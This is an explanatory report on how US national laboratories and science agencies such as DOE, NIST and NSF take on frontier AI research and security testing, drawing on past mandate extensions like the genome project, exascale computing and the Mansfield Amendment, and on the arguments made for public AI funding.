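# How National Laboratories and Science Agencies Take On Frontier AI Research and Security

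## The agencies, their founding purposes and what a mandate is

The United States does much of its public research through laboratories and agencies founded long before large AI models existed. Several now work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, agreed in January 2025 to run OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which grew out of a government office for weights and measures, examines commercial AI models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. The National Security Agency (NSA), which mainly intercepts and decodes foreign communications, opened an AI Security Center in 2023.

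None of the three was given AI work in its founding documents, so each acquired it later. The same is true of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which mostly fund research by others.

| Body | Founded | Founding law or order | Purpose at the founding | Parent today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE) | 1943 (Los Alamos) | Wartime Army project, then the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Build nuclear weapons; later, develop atomic energy | DOE |
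| NIST | 3 March 1901 | Act to establish the National Bureau of Standards | Give US industry and science reliable measurement | Department of Commerce |
| NSF | 10 May 1950 | National Science Foundation Act of 1950 | Support basic research and scientific education | None (independent agency) |
| NSA | 4 November 1952 | Memorandum by President Truman, 24 October 1952 | Put interception and codebreaking under one control | Department of Defense |
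| DARPA | 7 February 1958 | Department of Defense Directive 5105.15 | Keep the country from being surprised by an enemy's technology | Department of Defense |

### What the founders wanted

The Army opened Los Alamos as part of the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build an atomic bomb. Congress did not legislate for this work until after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over the Army's laboratories at the start of 1947 and could use contractors to do its research. Sandia became a separate laboratory in 1949, and Livermore opened in 1952 as a second centre for bomb design. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and moved the laboratories into the new DOE in 1977. Since 2000, these three weapons laboratories have served the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains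 the nuclear stockpile. DOE's other 14 laboratories mostly do energy research and open science.

NIST is much older and was founded for commercial reasons. According to NIST's history, Congress wanted to repair "a second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. *An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901) turned the existing Office of Standard Weights and Measures into a bureau. The bureau was to keep the national standards, compare other standards with them, test and calibrate measuring apparatus, and determine physical constants and the properties of materials when good figures were not available elsewhere. It was to do this for governments and, for a fee, for any firm, university or individual in the country. The bureau answered to the Treasury at first and took its present name in 1988.

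When the bureau took stock in 1914, it found that it had "virtually to rewrite" that list of functions, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *March 1901* recounts that the bureau later began work on flight, meteorology, atomic energy and cryogenics, partly to help other agencies.

Congress gave NSF a broader purpose but fewer means of pursuing it. The *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* lists promoting science, health, prosperity and national defence in its title. It directed the foundation to support basic research through grants and contracts, and to avoid "undue concentration" of that research. The foundation could support military research only at the request of the Secretary of Defense, and it could not operate laboratories. NSF therefore takes part in AI research as a funder. In 2025, it joined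 the chipmaker Nvidia in paying the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build open models for scientists.

NSF's *History* describes the agency's mission as unchanged since 1950. The wording is the same, but Congress added applied research to the agency's powers in 1968, according to another NSF page. Much AI engineering would not fit easily under a law that covered only basic research.

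The executive branch created both the NSA and DARPA. Truman's memorandum, secret at the time, made decoding foreign communications a national responsibility and put the Secretary of Defense in charge of it. Congress did not pass a law about the NSA until 1959, and that law dealt mainly with staffing. DARPA began as ARPA (the "D" was added in 1972), four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy created it by directive, and Congress confirmed his authority in a statute five days later. DARPA has no laboratories, and its programme managers hire companies and universities for projects that last a few years.

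### The four layers of a mandate

An agency's mandate is what it is empowered, directed and paid to do. Its founding purpose is a poor guide to what it may do today. In the United States, a mandate is made up of statutes, appropriations, presidential directions and contracts. Any of these can provide a mandate extension, which gives an existing body a task its founders did not foresee.

A statute lists an agency's functions and establishes whom it answers to. It stays in force until Congress changes it, which makes it the firmest layer of a mandate and the slowest to change. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 brought AI into this layer. According to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code, the act added a section to the law on NIST and amended two sections of the law on NSF. The NIST section directs the agency to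 support research on measuring AI and to write a voluntary framework for managing its risks.

Congress now normally permits a programme in one act, the authorization, and pays for it in another, the appropriation, usually a year at a time. In 1901 a single law did both for the Bureau of Standards. It listed fourteen posts, from a director at $5,000 a year to a labourer at $600, and appropriated the $27,140 to pay them, along with another $100,000 towards a fireproof laboratory. Agencies may spend money only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it, so a programme with an authorization but no appropriation has no money to operate. Congress also regularly funds programmes whose authorization has lapsed, and the appropriation then generally counts as sufficient permission.

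Presidential direction, which means executive orders and memoranda, is fast and can be very specific. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order behind DOE's programme of AI for science, gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges. The Secretary had 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of a shared computing platform on one of them, "subject to available appropriations". That condition reflects a limit on executive orders, which can tell a department how to use the powers and money it has but cannot give it more of either. An order to one department can also involve another. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure.

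Companies are harder to reach this way. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It "encourages" developers to let the government and some critical infrastructure operators use new models for 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026); earlier drafts had set 90 days. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

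### How a contractor-run laboratory gets its tasks

Contracts are the remaining layer, and they matter most at the national laboratories. NIST's scientists are federal employees, while nearly everyone at Los Alamos works for Triad National Security, a company that Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California formed to run the laboratory. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment. Officials call this arrangement government-owned, contractor-operated, and it goes back to 1943, when the Army hired the University of California to manage Los Alamos. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one of the 17 DOE laboratories with a federal workforce.

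A presidential order on AI therefore binds the Energy Secretary and does not directly bind a physicist at Los Alamos. It reaches the physicist in steps:

1. Congress appropriates money to a DOE account, for example for weapons research or for advanced computing.
2. The DOE office in charge of that account decides what work it wants from which laboratory. Often the laboratory's own scientists have proposed the work.
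3. The office issues a work authorization under the laboratory's operating contract, with a scope, a budget and a schedule.
4. The contractor assigns its staff. DOE grades the contractor each year, and the grade affects its fee and its chance of keeping the contract.

Another agency or a company can also pay a laboratory for a project if DOE agrees that the work fits the laboratory's mission and does not compete with private firms. A laboratory's director may spend a capped share of the budget on research that the laboratory chooses. A laboratory can therefore work on a subject for years before any order from Washington mentions it, so its AI work probably began before the first executive order about it.

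The 16 contractor-run laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Federal purchasing rules reserve this status for institutions that meet a long-term research need which neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The status does not depend on who owns the buildings. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, runs FFRDCs from its own offices. An FFRDC gets unusual access to government plans and companies' confidential data. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its position to compete with private firms. This last restriction may make a company more willing to show a laboratory an unreleased frontier AI model, but it also makes it awkward for the laboratory to offer AI products or services that a company already sells.

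People have argued about contractor operation for decades. Its defenders say that contractors can hire faster and pay better than the civil service, and that their scientists can more easily give the government unwelcome advice. Critics point to weak control over public money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, has kept DOE's management of contracts on its list of high-risk programmes since 1990. A commission that Congress created to review the laboratories made nearly the opposite complaint in 2015. It found that DOE had come to supervise individual transactions, although the model was meant to have DOE tell the laboratories what the country needed and let them decide how to do it. Both complaints can be true, and a large new AI programme gives each side new examples to cite.

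### Frontier AI and "super intelligence"

"Frontier" is a relative term, and models that were at the frontier in 2024 no longer are. A mandate that names a particular model or level of ability therefore goes out of date before the agency has finished hiring. Private companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build nearly all frontier models, so an agency that wants to study one usually has to get it from its developer.

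US law is broader. The US Code defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to meet goals that people have set, which covers spam filters as well as frontier models. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Under the order, SI means whatever the law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

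Agency names then changed too. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that existing rules on AI stay the same unless Congress legislates. NIST's testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. Usage is still mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that DOE had announced a round of Genesis awards using the term "Super Intelligence", although half of the 12 science projects on its list had "AI" in their titles.

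Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system well beyond human ability. To avoid confusion, this text keeps "AI" and calls the NIST centre CAISI, the abbreviation of its previous name. It also keeps "Department of Defense". Trump renamed the department the Department of War by executive order in 2025, but a formal change needs an act of Congress.

### Three kinds of AI work

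Agencies use the same label for three quite different activities, and NIST's *Super intelligence*, the agency's overview of its AI work, covers all three on a single page.

The most common way for an agency to take on AI is to use it for its existing mission. NIST researchers, for instance, run automated laboratories in which AI conducts experiments on materials. The AI is equipment, like a microscope, and the product is still a measurement or a material. An agency rarely needs new legal authority for this, though it may well need money.

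Agencies also build AI capability as an end in itself, in the form of models, data collections and computing systems for other people to use. The largest current example is the shared platform that the Genesis order requires. For this kind of work, unlike the automated laboratory, an agency has to explain why the government should build something that companies are already building with far more money.

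AI security testing means examining AI models, usually ones developed by others, for capabilities that threaten national security. In 2026, for example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The testing methods are still being developed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of test questions on chemical risk that came out in October. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

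These activities overlap. "AI for science", the usual name for what the Genesis Mission does, covers both using AI in research and building it for research. The same people may also work on more than one activity: a weapons chemist who uses a model at work is well placed to judge whether it would help someone build a weapon. Still, the end product of a programme determines which layer of the agency's mandate is likely to cause problems. When the agency is building AI, that layer is usually the appropriation, and when it is testing AI, the problem is access. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without permission because Z.ai had published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To examine an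 American company's unreleased model under a voluntary agreement, it needs the company's consent.

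## Showing that the new work fits the old purpose: lessons from earlier extensions

An agency that wants a new task has to explain why the task belongs to it. Officials usually argue from the agency's founding purpose. For example, an agency that Congress told to study radiation can argue that it should learn to read DNA because radiation damages DNA. A broad enough purpose can justify almost anything this way, and the purposes of the national laboratories are very broad. DOE has made such arguments for a genome project, for simulating nuclear weapons and for a generation of supercomputers, and all three are old enough to judge. By contrast, Congress once made the Defense Department drop research that the department could not tie to a military function.

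### The human genome, from 1986

After the Second World War, Congress charged DOE's predecessors with studying genetic damage, especially from radiation, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and the HGP*. Scientists followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and their children for decades. A child carries only some dozens of new mutations among about three billion pairs of DNA letters, and the methods available in the 1980s could examine too little DNA to show whether radiation had raised that number.

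In October 1985, Charles DeLisi, a biophysicist who had just taken charge of health and environmental research at DOE, was reading a draft report on this problem when he thought of a project to sequence the whole genome. Others had the idea too. UC Santa Cruz's *The 1985 Santa Cruz Workshop* recounts that Robert Sinsheimer, then the university's chancellor, had gathered biologists that year to discuss a sequencing institute. Sinsheimer never got his institute, but DeLisi had a budget and laboratories, and by May 1986 he had held a workshop in Santa Fe and sent his superiors a proposal.

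The U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) advisory committee on health research set out the full argument in a 1987 report. It began with DOE's duty to understand the health effects of radiation and of the by-products of energy production, which had led the department to support work on mutations and DNA repair. To go further, researchers needed a reference sequence and much cheaper ways of reading DNA, and developing those would take physicists, engineers and computer scientists as well as biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, was the obvious rival, but the committee called the development of these tools "distinct from the current national effort in human biology and genetics".

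Part of this was easy to check. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later wrote that the scientific foundation "already existed at the national laboratories", and this was largely true. Los Alamos and Livermore had machines that could sort chromosomes, and Los Alamos ran GenBank, the national database of DNA sequences. The connection between radiation and the entire genome was weaker. A reference sequence would help people who study mutations, but it would help medical geneticists far more, and medical genetics was NIH's responsibility.

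Many biologists objected, fearing that one huge project would take money from small grants and that most of the sequence would be meaningless. Some also doubted DOE's motives. The geneticist David Botstein called the plan a programme for unemployed bomb-makers. James Wyngaarden, then director of NIH, compared it to the National Bureau of Standards offering to build a bomber. In 1988, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, endorsed a modified project. It wanted maps of the chromosomes, studies of simpler organisms and better technology before large-scale sequencing began.

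NIH and DOE agreed that year to cooperate and launched the project in 1990. DOE had done "most of the early running", according to *DOE's Genome Project Comes of Age*, a news article from about 1991, but NIH soon overtook it. Of the project's $135 million for 1991, NIH had $87 million. DOE's laboratories concentrated on technology and computing, and eventually sequenced chromosomes 5, 16 and 19. The partners declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of plan.

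The objectors were therefore right that another agency was better placed to lead, but wrong that the work was not worth doing. DOE's claim that the project fit its mission justified starting it and doing a share of the work, but not running all of it. The sequencing institute that DOE set up for its share continued after the project ended, and moved on to plants and microbes relevant to energy and the environment.

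### Weapons simulation, from 1995

The United States exploded its last nuclear test in September 1992. In 1995 President Clinton announced that the country would keep its arsenal without explosive testing (Russell, 2015, *‘ASCI’ Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*). This created a problem for the weapons laboratories, because plutonium, plastics and high explosives change with age, and engineers sometimes have to replace parts with new ones made differently. Designers could previously settle doubts about such changes by exploding a weapon under the Nevada desert.

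Once the laboratories could no longer observe nuclear explosions, they turned to calculating how weapons would behave. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes a shift from confidence based on explosive tests to "science-based validated simulation". Scientists would model a weapon's physics on a computer, then compare the results with records of past tests and with new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Older codes had often saved computing time by treating a weapon as symmetrical. Because cracks and corrosion are asymmetrical, the new codes had to work in three dimensions and needed far larger computers.

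That reasoning led to the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). An undated slide titled *DOE's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative* describes it as a five-year programme costing $1 billion. Its first machine, ASCI Red, which Sandia and Intel deployed in 1996, was the first computer to reach one trillion operations a second, according to Sandia Lab News (2024). The programme aimed to reach 100 trillion by 2004. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory linked that goal to the ageing of the stockpile when it described its own ten-trillion machine in 2000. The designers who had seen real tests were also ageing, and managers wanted the new codes working while those designers were still around to criticise them. Livermore received a machine with the target speed in 2005, about a year late.

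In this case officials did not have to argue that the new task fit the founding purpose, because the laboratories already had to vouch for the weapons and a president had ended nuclear testing, their main means of doing so. No other body had the test records or could lawfully see most of them. Even so, nobody knew whether simulation would be enough. NNSA (2022) wrote in its own 25-year history that success had been "far from certain". Some supporters of arms control thought the government was buying the laboratories' support for a test-ban treaty. The Senate rejected that treaty in 1999, partly because many senators doubted that the substitute for testing would work.

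The directors of the three laboratories have since had to report every year on the condition of the stockpile and on whether the country needs to test again. This is a serious check, because a wrong answer would matter enormously, but the directors also run the programme. The work has no natural end, because the stockpile keeps ageing and each computer wears out. The initiative became a permanent NNSA programme, Advanced Simulation and Computing.

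### Exascale computing, 2016 to 2024

The next target was exascale computing, a billion billion operations a second. The weapons laboratories wanted such a machine, and by then so did researchers in climate, fusion, chemistry and many other fields. In 2015 President Obama made exascale computing a national goal. His order gave ten agencies a role, and its stated purposes were economic competitiveness and scientific discovery, according to a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

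DOE's Office of Science and NNSA ran the resulting Exascale Computing Project together. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) lists four goals: running applications critical to DOE's missions, leaving behind maintainable software, keeping the US supercomputing industry healthy, and maintaining international leadership. Only the first is plainly a laboratory's need, and the other three would justify a supercomputer of any size at any time.

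Douglas Kothe of Sandia, a former director of the Exascale Computing Project, spoke frankly about it at a meeting in Paris. The laboratories chose 25 applications from 150 short proposals and spread them over ten DOE offices (Kothe, 2025, *Exascale Computing Project*). The applications covered subjects including wind farms, cancer drugs and earthquakes, and Kothe called the result a "grab bag" with no single decisive use. The breadth brought political support, and Kothe reports warm reactions from Congress, but it also made it harder to say which need the machines had to satisfy.

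The project itself cost about $1.8 billion, mostly for software and applications. DOE paid six hardware companies more than $280 million for research, and the companies covered 40 to 50% of the cost of that work. DOE bought the computers under separate contracts. Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore cost about $600 million each, and Aurora at Argonne cost about $500 million.

Frontier became the world's first exascale computer in May 2022. Workers finished installing Aurora in June 2023, and El Capitan ranked first in the world in November 2024. Diachin described the project as "on time, under budget". That description is fair for the software project, which had its own schedule, but less fair for Aurora. DOE had first ordered a smaller Aurora for 2018, then replaced it with an exascale machine due in 2021.

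Unusually for research, the managers had fixed measures of success in advance.

| What the project measured | Pass mark | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Applications running at least 50 times better than at the start | 6 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Other science and energy applications able to run their chosen problem | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weapons applications able to run their chosen problem | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
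| Points for getting software products into use | 34 of 68 | 63.5 of 68 |
| Milestones met by hardware companies | 214 of 267 | 267 of 267 |

The pass marks were low, at about half in most rows, and the teams beat them easily. By May 2024, nine applications had improved by factors of 70 to 3,467. The codes therefore ran well on the new machines, but these figures do not measure discoveries made with them, which would take longer to assess and which nobody had promised by a set date.

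Fixed goals also had drawbacks. The project's statement of need dated from 2016, and Kothe complains that people came to treat it as "Commandments". AI advanced quickly over the next few years, but the project spent arguably less than 5% of its money on it. Its leaders took six months to persuade their sponsors to allow any formal AI work. When they offered to simulate a quantum computer, DOE told them to "stay in our lane", which Kothe thinks was probably good advice. The project closed in 2024 with no formal next phase, although much of its software still needed maintenance.

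### A strict test: the Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana wanted civilian agencies to take over much of the basic research that the military was paying for. His amendment became section 203 of that year's defence authorization act, which barred the Defense Department from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Anyone who wanted to fund a project now had to show that it had such a relationship.

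Until then, the military had been generous in funding research. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) describes how the armed services supported a Princeton group that tested theories of gravity. The research was cheap and harmless, it might prove useful, and it kept officers in touch with people whose advice they might want. The group's last paper to acknowledge Navy support appeared in 1972.

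Mansfield asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to check how the department had applied his test. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* found that the services had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Only 220 of these used that year's funds, and they accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2% of the research budget.

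The Defense Department had given its reviewers no common guidance, so they treated similar projects differently. Army headquarters restored 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had rejected. In the Navy, the first reviewers rejected five of 200 physics projects and the final reviewers rejected 47. Reviewers usually rejected projects because civilians had the same problem, because a civil agency was responsible for the subject, or because any application was too distant. Some of the decisions were strange. The Navy dropped research on preventing tooth decay, on the grounds that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit, and the Air Force dropped studies of birds colliding with aircraft.

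ARPA, as DARPA was then called, read the law more broadly and disqualified no projects. It kept, for example, a project of nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural science that GAO thought might belong to NSF. But *Man and Machine* (2013), a history of AI, blames the amendment for pushing the agency away from open-ended AI research. That account and the auditors' could both be right, because a manager who expects hard questions about relevance will stop approving some projects long before anyone cancels one.

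This caution began before the law. In *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007), a former Navy research manager remembers deciding, in about 1968, not to recommend any project without a written statement of its relevance to the Navy. Her branch heads were furious, especially those in fields like pure mathematics. GAO made a reasonable argument for her position when it reviewed the Air Force's basic research, pointing out that money spent on loosely related work was no longer available for closely related work.

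Congress softened the test within a year, so that a potential relationship to a military function was enough, but the funding did not return. The amendment was only one cause of the decline. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* shows that defence spending on basic research had already peaked in 1965–66, and Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) describes how the Nixon administration cut science funding across the government at the turn of the 1970s.

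The economists Daniel Gross, Bhaven Sampat and Hansen Zhang have now measured what followed. The Defense Department's university contracts fell by nearly 70% in real terms between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, according to the introduction to their paper, quoted in the Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*. The economists combined about a dozen sources, mostly covering 1960 to 1990, on grants, university finances, scientists' careers, publications and patents. The most important source, a 1970 national register of scientists, shows who had defence money just before most of it disappeared. They used it to rank universities, fields and individuals by their dependence on the military, then compared what happened to the more and less dependent ones after 1970.

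*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that the losses were broad. Publications and PhD training declined in the universities and fields that had relied on the Pentagon. Early-career scientists with defence funding became more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Some of them patented more, but nationally, innovation that drew on science declined in the affected technologies, and the US lead over other countries narrowed in the affected fields. The military also lost out. Fewer PhDs went to work in the defence industry, and defence patents that drew on science rose at first in the most exposed technologies, then went into a long decline.

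The study measures the loss of military money from all causes, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from Mansfield's test. If other agencies were cutting the same fields at the same time, their cuts may also have caused some of the damage. The study still weakens a common defence of strict tests, that an agency loses nothing of its own by giving up research with no visible use to it. The military had been getting trained people and new techniques from research whose relevance it could not have demonstrated project by project.

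### The Galvin report and the search for missions

A loose test also has drawbacks, which were easier to see at DOE in the 1990s. The Cold War had ended, the weapons laboratories expected less work, and the Clinton administration was encouraging them to help American industry compete. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, to lead a task force on their future. Its 23 members worked for ten months, according to AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995).

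The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995) described it as ironic that the laboratories were "searching so hard for new missions" when so much of their traditional work remained undone. The report said that their budget was larger than their agenda required and that it was unrealistic for them to keep their size by claiming new missions. It listed "excessive scrambling" for such work among the symptoms of institutional stress.

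The task force was willing to see the laboratories apply their main skills, which it said included high-performance computing, to new problems, but it attached conditions. Managers should control such work carefully and should not expect it to grow into a new mission. The laboratories should also keep out of fields that universities, companies or other agencies already handled well. The task force did not consider technology that mainly benefited private companies a proper mission for the laboratories.

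The laboratories took this surprisingly well. In 1995 Physics Today reported that hope for their future had risen "by leaps and bounds", because the panel had responded to the directors' complaints and opposed the push into industrial partnerships. Berkeley Lab's newsletter led with a different part of the report. The main message in *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories* (Yarris, 1995) is that government ownership and operation works badly and that DOE should pay for results without dictating methods. That suggests a reply to the charge of scrambling, which is that laboratories funded through hundreds of separately managed projects will naturally look for more projects. Auditors who testified to Congress that March also put much of the blame on the department. Their testimony, *Alternatives for Clearer Missions and Better Management at the National Laboratories*,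 said that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions and that DOE had made too little use of their talents.

Little changed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fixing the National Laboratory System* counts the Galvin report among studies that had produced "a mountain of incompatible recommendations". The task force proposed "energy" as a common purpose to give the laboratories focus, but that purpose was too broad to rule much out. The task force itself remarked that "virtually everything the laboratories do is energy", and its examples included lasers for destroying blood clots and the study of the human genetic code.

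### Four questions about fit

Since the wording of a purpose settles so little, it is better to ask about the work itself. The earlier cases suggest four questions.

An agency has a stronger claim to a new task if it has something scarce that the task requires. The weapons laboratories had secret test data that nobody else could buy. The genome teams had chromosome sorters and good programmers, which gave them a head start of a few years. If others can buy or copy an advantage, it supports the agency's claim only for about as long as that takes them.

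One way to check whether the old mission needs the result is to ask whether the agency would have to do the work even without new money. The weapons laboratories would have had to find some substitute for testing. DOE's radiation biologists needed better ways of reading DNA, but they could have carried on for years without a complete human genome. Exascale computing was similarly necessary for weapons work, but less so for most of its other applications.

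An agency should ask early whether some other body is better placed to do the new work. Someone outside the agency should answer, because the agency's own advisers may be the ones recommending the work, as DOE's were with the genome project. If another body is better placed, the agency may still have a useful role. NIH was better placed to lead the genome project, but DOE still did useful work on a part that suited it.

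A new task can fit an agency's purpose even if it has no defined end. Sequencing the genome would end with the last chromosome, and the exascale project had a table of targets to meet. Weapons simulation has no such endpoint, yet it is probably the best fit of the three. But without an endpoint, Congress has no obvious moment to ask whether the work should continue, so someone has to create one.

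None of these questions requires a direct link between every project and the mission. The Defense Department required such a link in 1970 and lost its research on birds and aircraft.

### How AI came to the laboratories

DOE's laboratories had used machine learning for years before they proposed a large programme devoted to it. The proposal took shape between July and October 2019, when Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley held four public meetings called "AI for Science". More than 1,000 people took part, most of them scientists. In February 2020, the organisers published a report on what AI might do for each of the laboratories' fields over the following decade.

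The argument resembled the one for the genome. The laboratories' telescopes, X-ray sources and particle detectors were producing more data than people could analyse. Their simulations were slow, and a model trained on earlier results could often approximate them well in a fraction of the time. The exascale machines then under construction relied on graphics processors, the chips that companies were using to train AI. DOE would therefore soon own some of the best computers for training AI, although it had bought them for other work.

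The Exascale Computing Project supplied some early evidence that AI could fit DOE's existing purpose. After its sponsors agreed, its leaders set aside $500,000 for each of eight laboratories and told the scientists to organise themselves, Kothe recalls. Four teams later tried AI methods on Frontier in work on wind turbines, fusion control, reactor materials and climate. According to Diachin, the materials team trained accurate models of tungsten alloys in a day, which had previously taken weeks. The alloys were candidates for the inner walls of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Fusion research was already part of DOE's purpose, and AI made it faster.

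A second round of workshops followed in 2022, with the weapons laboratories more prominent. The resulting report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, came out in May 2023. It went well beyond faster simulation, proposing large general models trained on scientific data, automated laboratories, and AI that writes scientific software. Between the workshops and the report, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies began spending on AI at a rate no science agency could match.

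The case for fit was strongest for the more modest proposals. A model trained to approximate a fusion plasma serves a need DOE already had, and few others have the data to build one. General models for science were harder to justify. The laboratories still had unusual instruments, classified data and people who knew both, but they could no longer count on having the largest computers, and several companies were better placed to train the models. Both reports also came from the laboratories that would do the work. They described hopes for the next ten years but, unlike the exascale project, did not specify what results would complete the work.

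## Making the national-security and industrial-base case for public money

An agency that can show AI fits its purpose still has to explain why taxpayers should pay for the work. This was easy for weapons simulation, which no company would have funded, but it is hard for AI because companies spend far more on it than any government does.

Since 2021, people asking Congress for money have relied on five arguments. The first is that China may overtake the United States. The second is that firms will not, or legally may not, do some of the necessary work. The third is that the state holds assets that nobody else has. The fourth is that the country needs a sound industrial base for AI, meaning the firms, factories, skills and supplies that its security depends on. The fifth is that public research makes private research more productive. Each argument supports different government purchases, and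 some of the arguments conflict.

### Who asked for the money

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission published its final report in March 2021. Its chapter on research, *Accelerating AI Innovation*, is mostly about weaknesses at home, though the commissioners also worried about China. A few firms in a few cities dominated American AI and concentrated on a single approach, machine learning. Between 2004 and 2018, 131 AI professors left universities for industry, and another 90 went part-time.

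The commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Spending was just under $1 billion in 2020. The commissioners explained the size of the target by noting that it would bring AI funding close to that of biomedical research. They also asked for $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025, according to AIP. DOE, NSF and NIST would have shared the civilian money with other agencies and a new National Technology Foundation. Congress never created the foundation, although in 2022 it gave NSF a technology directorate with a similar purpose. Federal spending on civilian AI research reached only about $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s.

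The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a more dramatic proposal. Congress set up this bipartisan body in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the supplies needed for the program a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

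The recommendation does not mention the national laboratories. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission had given no specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also presents AI as a race, and compares it to the space race, but relies mainly on companies to win it. The plan calls for the government to remove regulations, issue permits for data centres and power plants faster, and help companies export American AI to allies. It gives a smaller place to public research, which covers automated laboratories, scientific datasets, research on understanding and controlling models, and tests of frontier models for national-security risks.

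Darío Gil, who ran IBM's research division before he became DOE's Under Secretary for Science in 2025, bases his case for the Genesis Mission on the experimental facilities, data and computers DOE already owns. He wants to connect them into one system and double the productivity of American research within a decade.

### Rivalry with China

The argument from rivalry needs four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large and lasting military or economic advantage.
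2. China could take the lead.
3. American companies will not stay ahead without federal money.
4. The proposed spending would keep the United States ahead.

If all four premises are true, the government has a strong reason to spend the money. Public debate is mostly about China and the value of leading, so the last two premises get less attention than they should.

In 2024, Jacob Helberg, a USCC commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. That may well be right, but exploiting a technology is different from inventing it. A country could gain much of the advantage by adopting AI quickly, and a new federal project to build frontier models might do little to speed adoption.

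A newer, stronger version of the claim is that if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow with time, and a country that fell behind might never catch up. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds (December 2026), puts this possibility at the centre of the debate over American controls on technology for China. Washington can also protect a lead by restricting China's access to chips and computing power. Strictly enforcing those restrictions might do more than a research programme, and a government that relaxed them while paying for a race would undermine its own effort.

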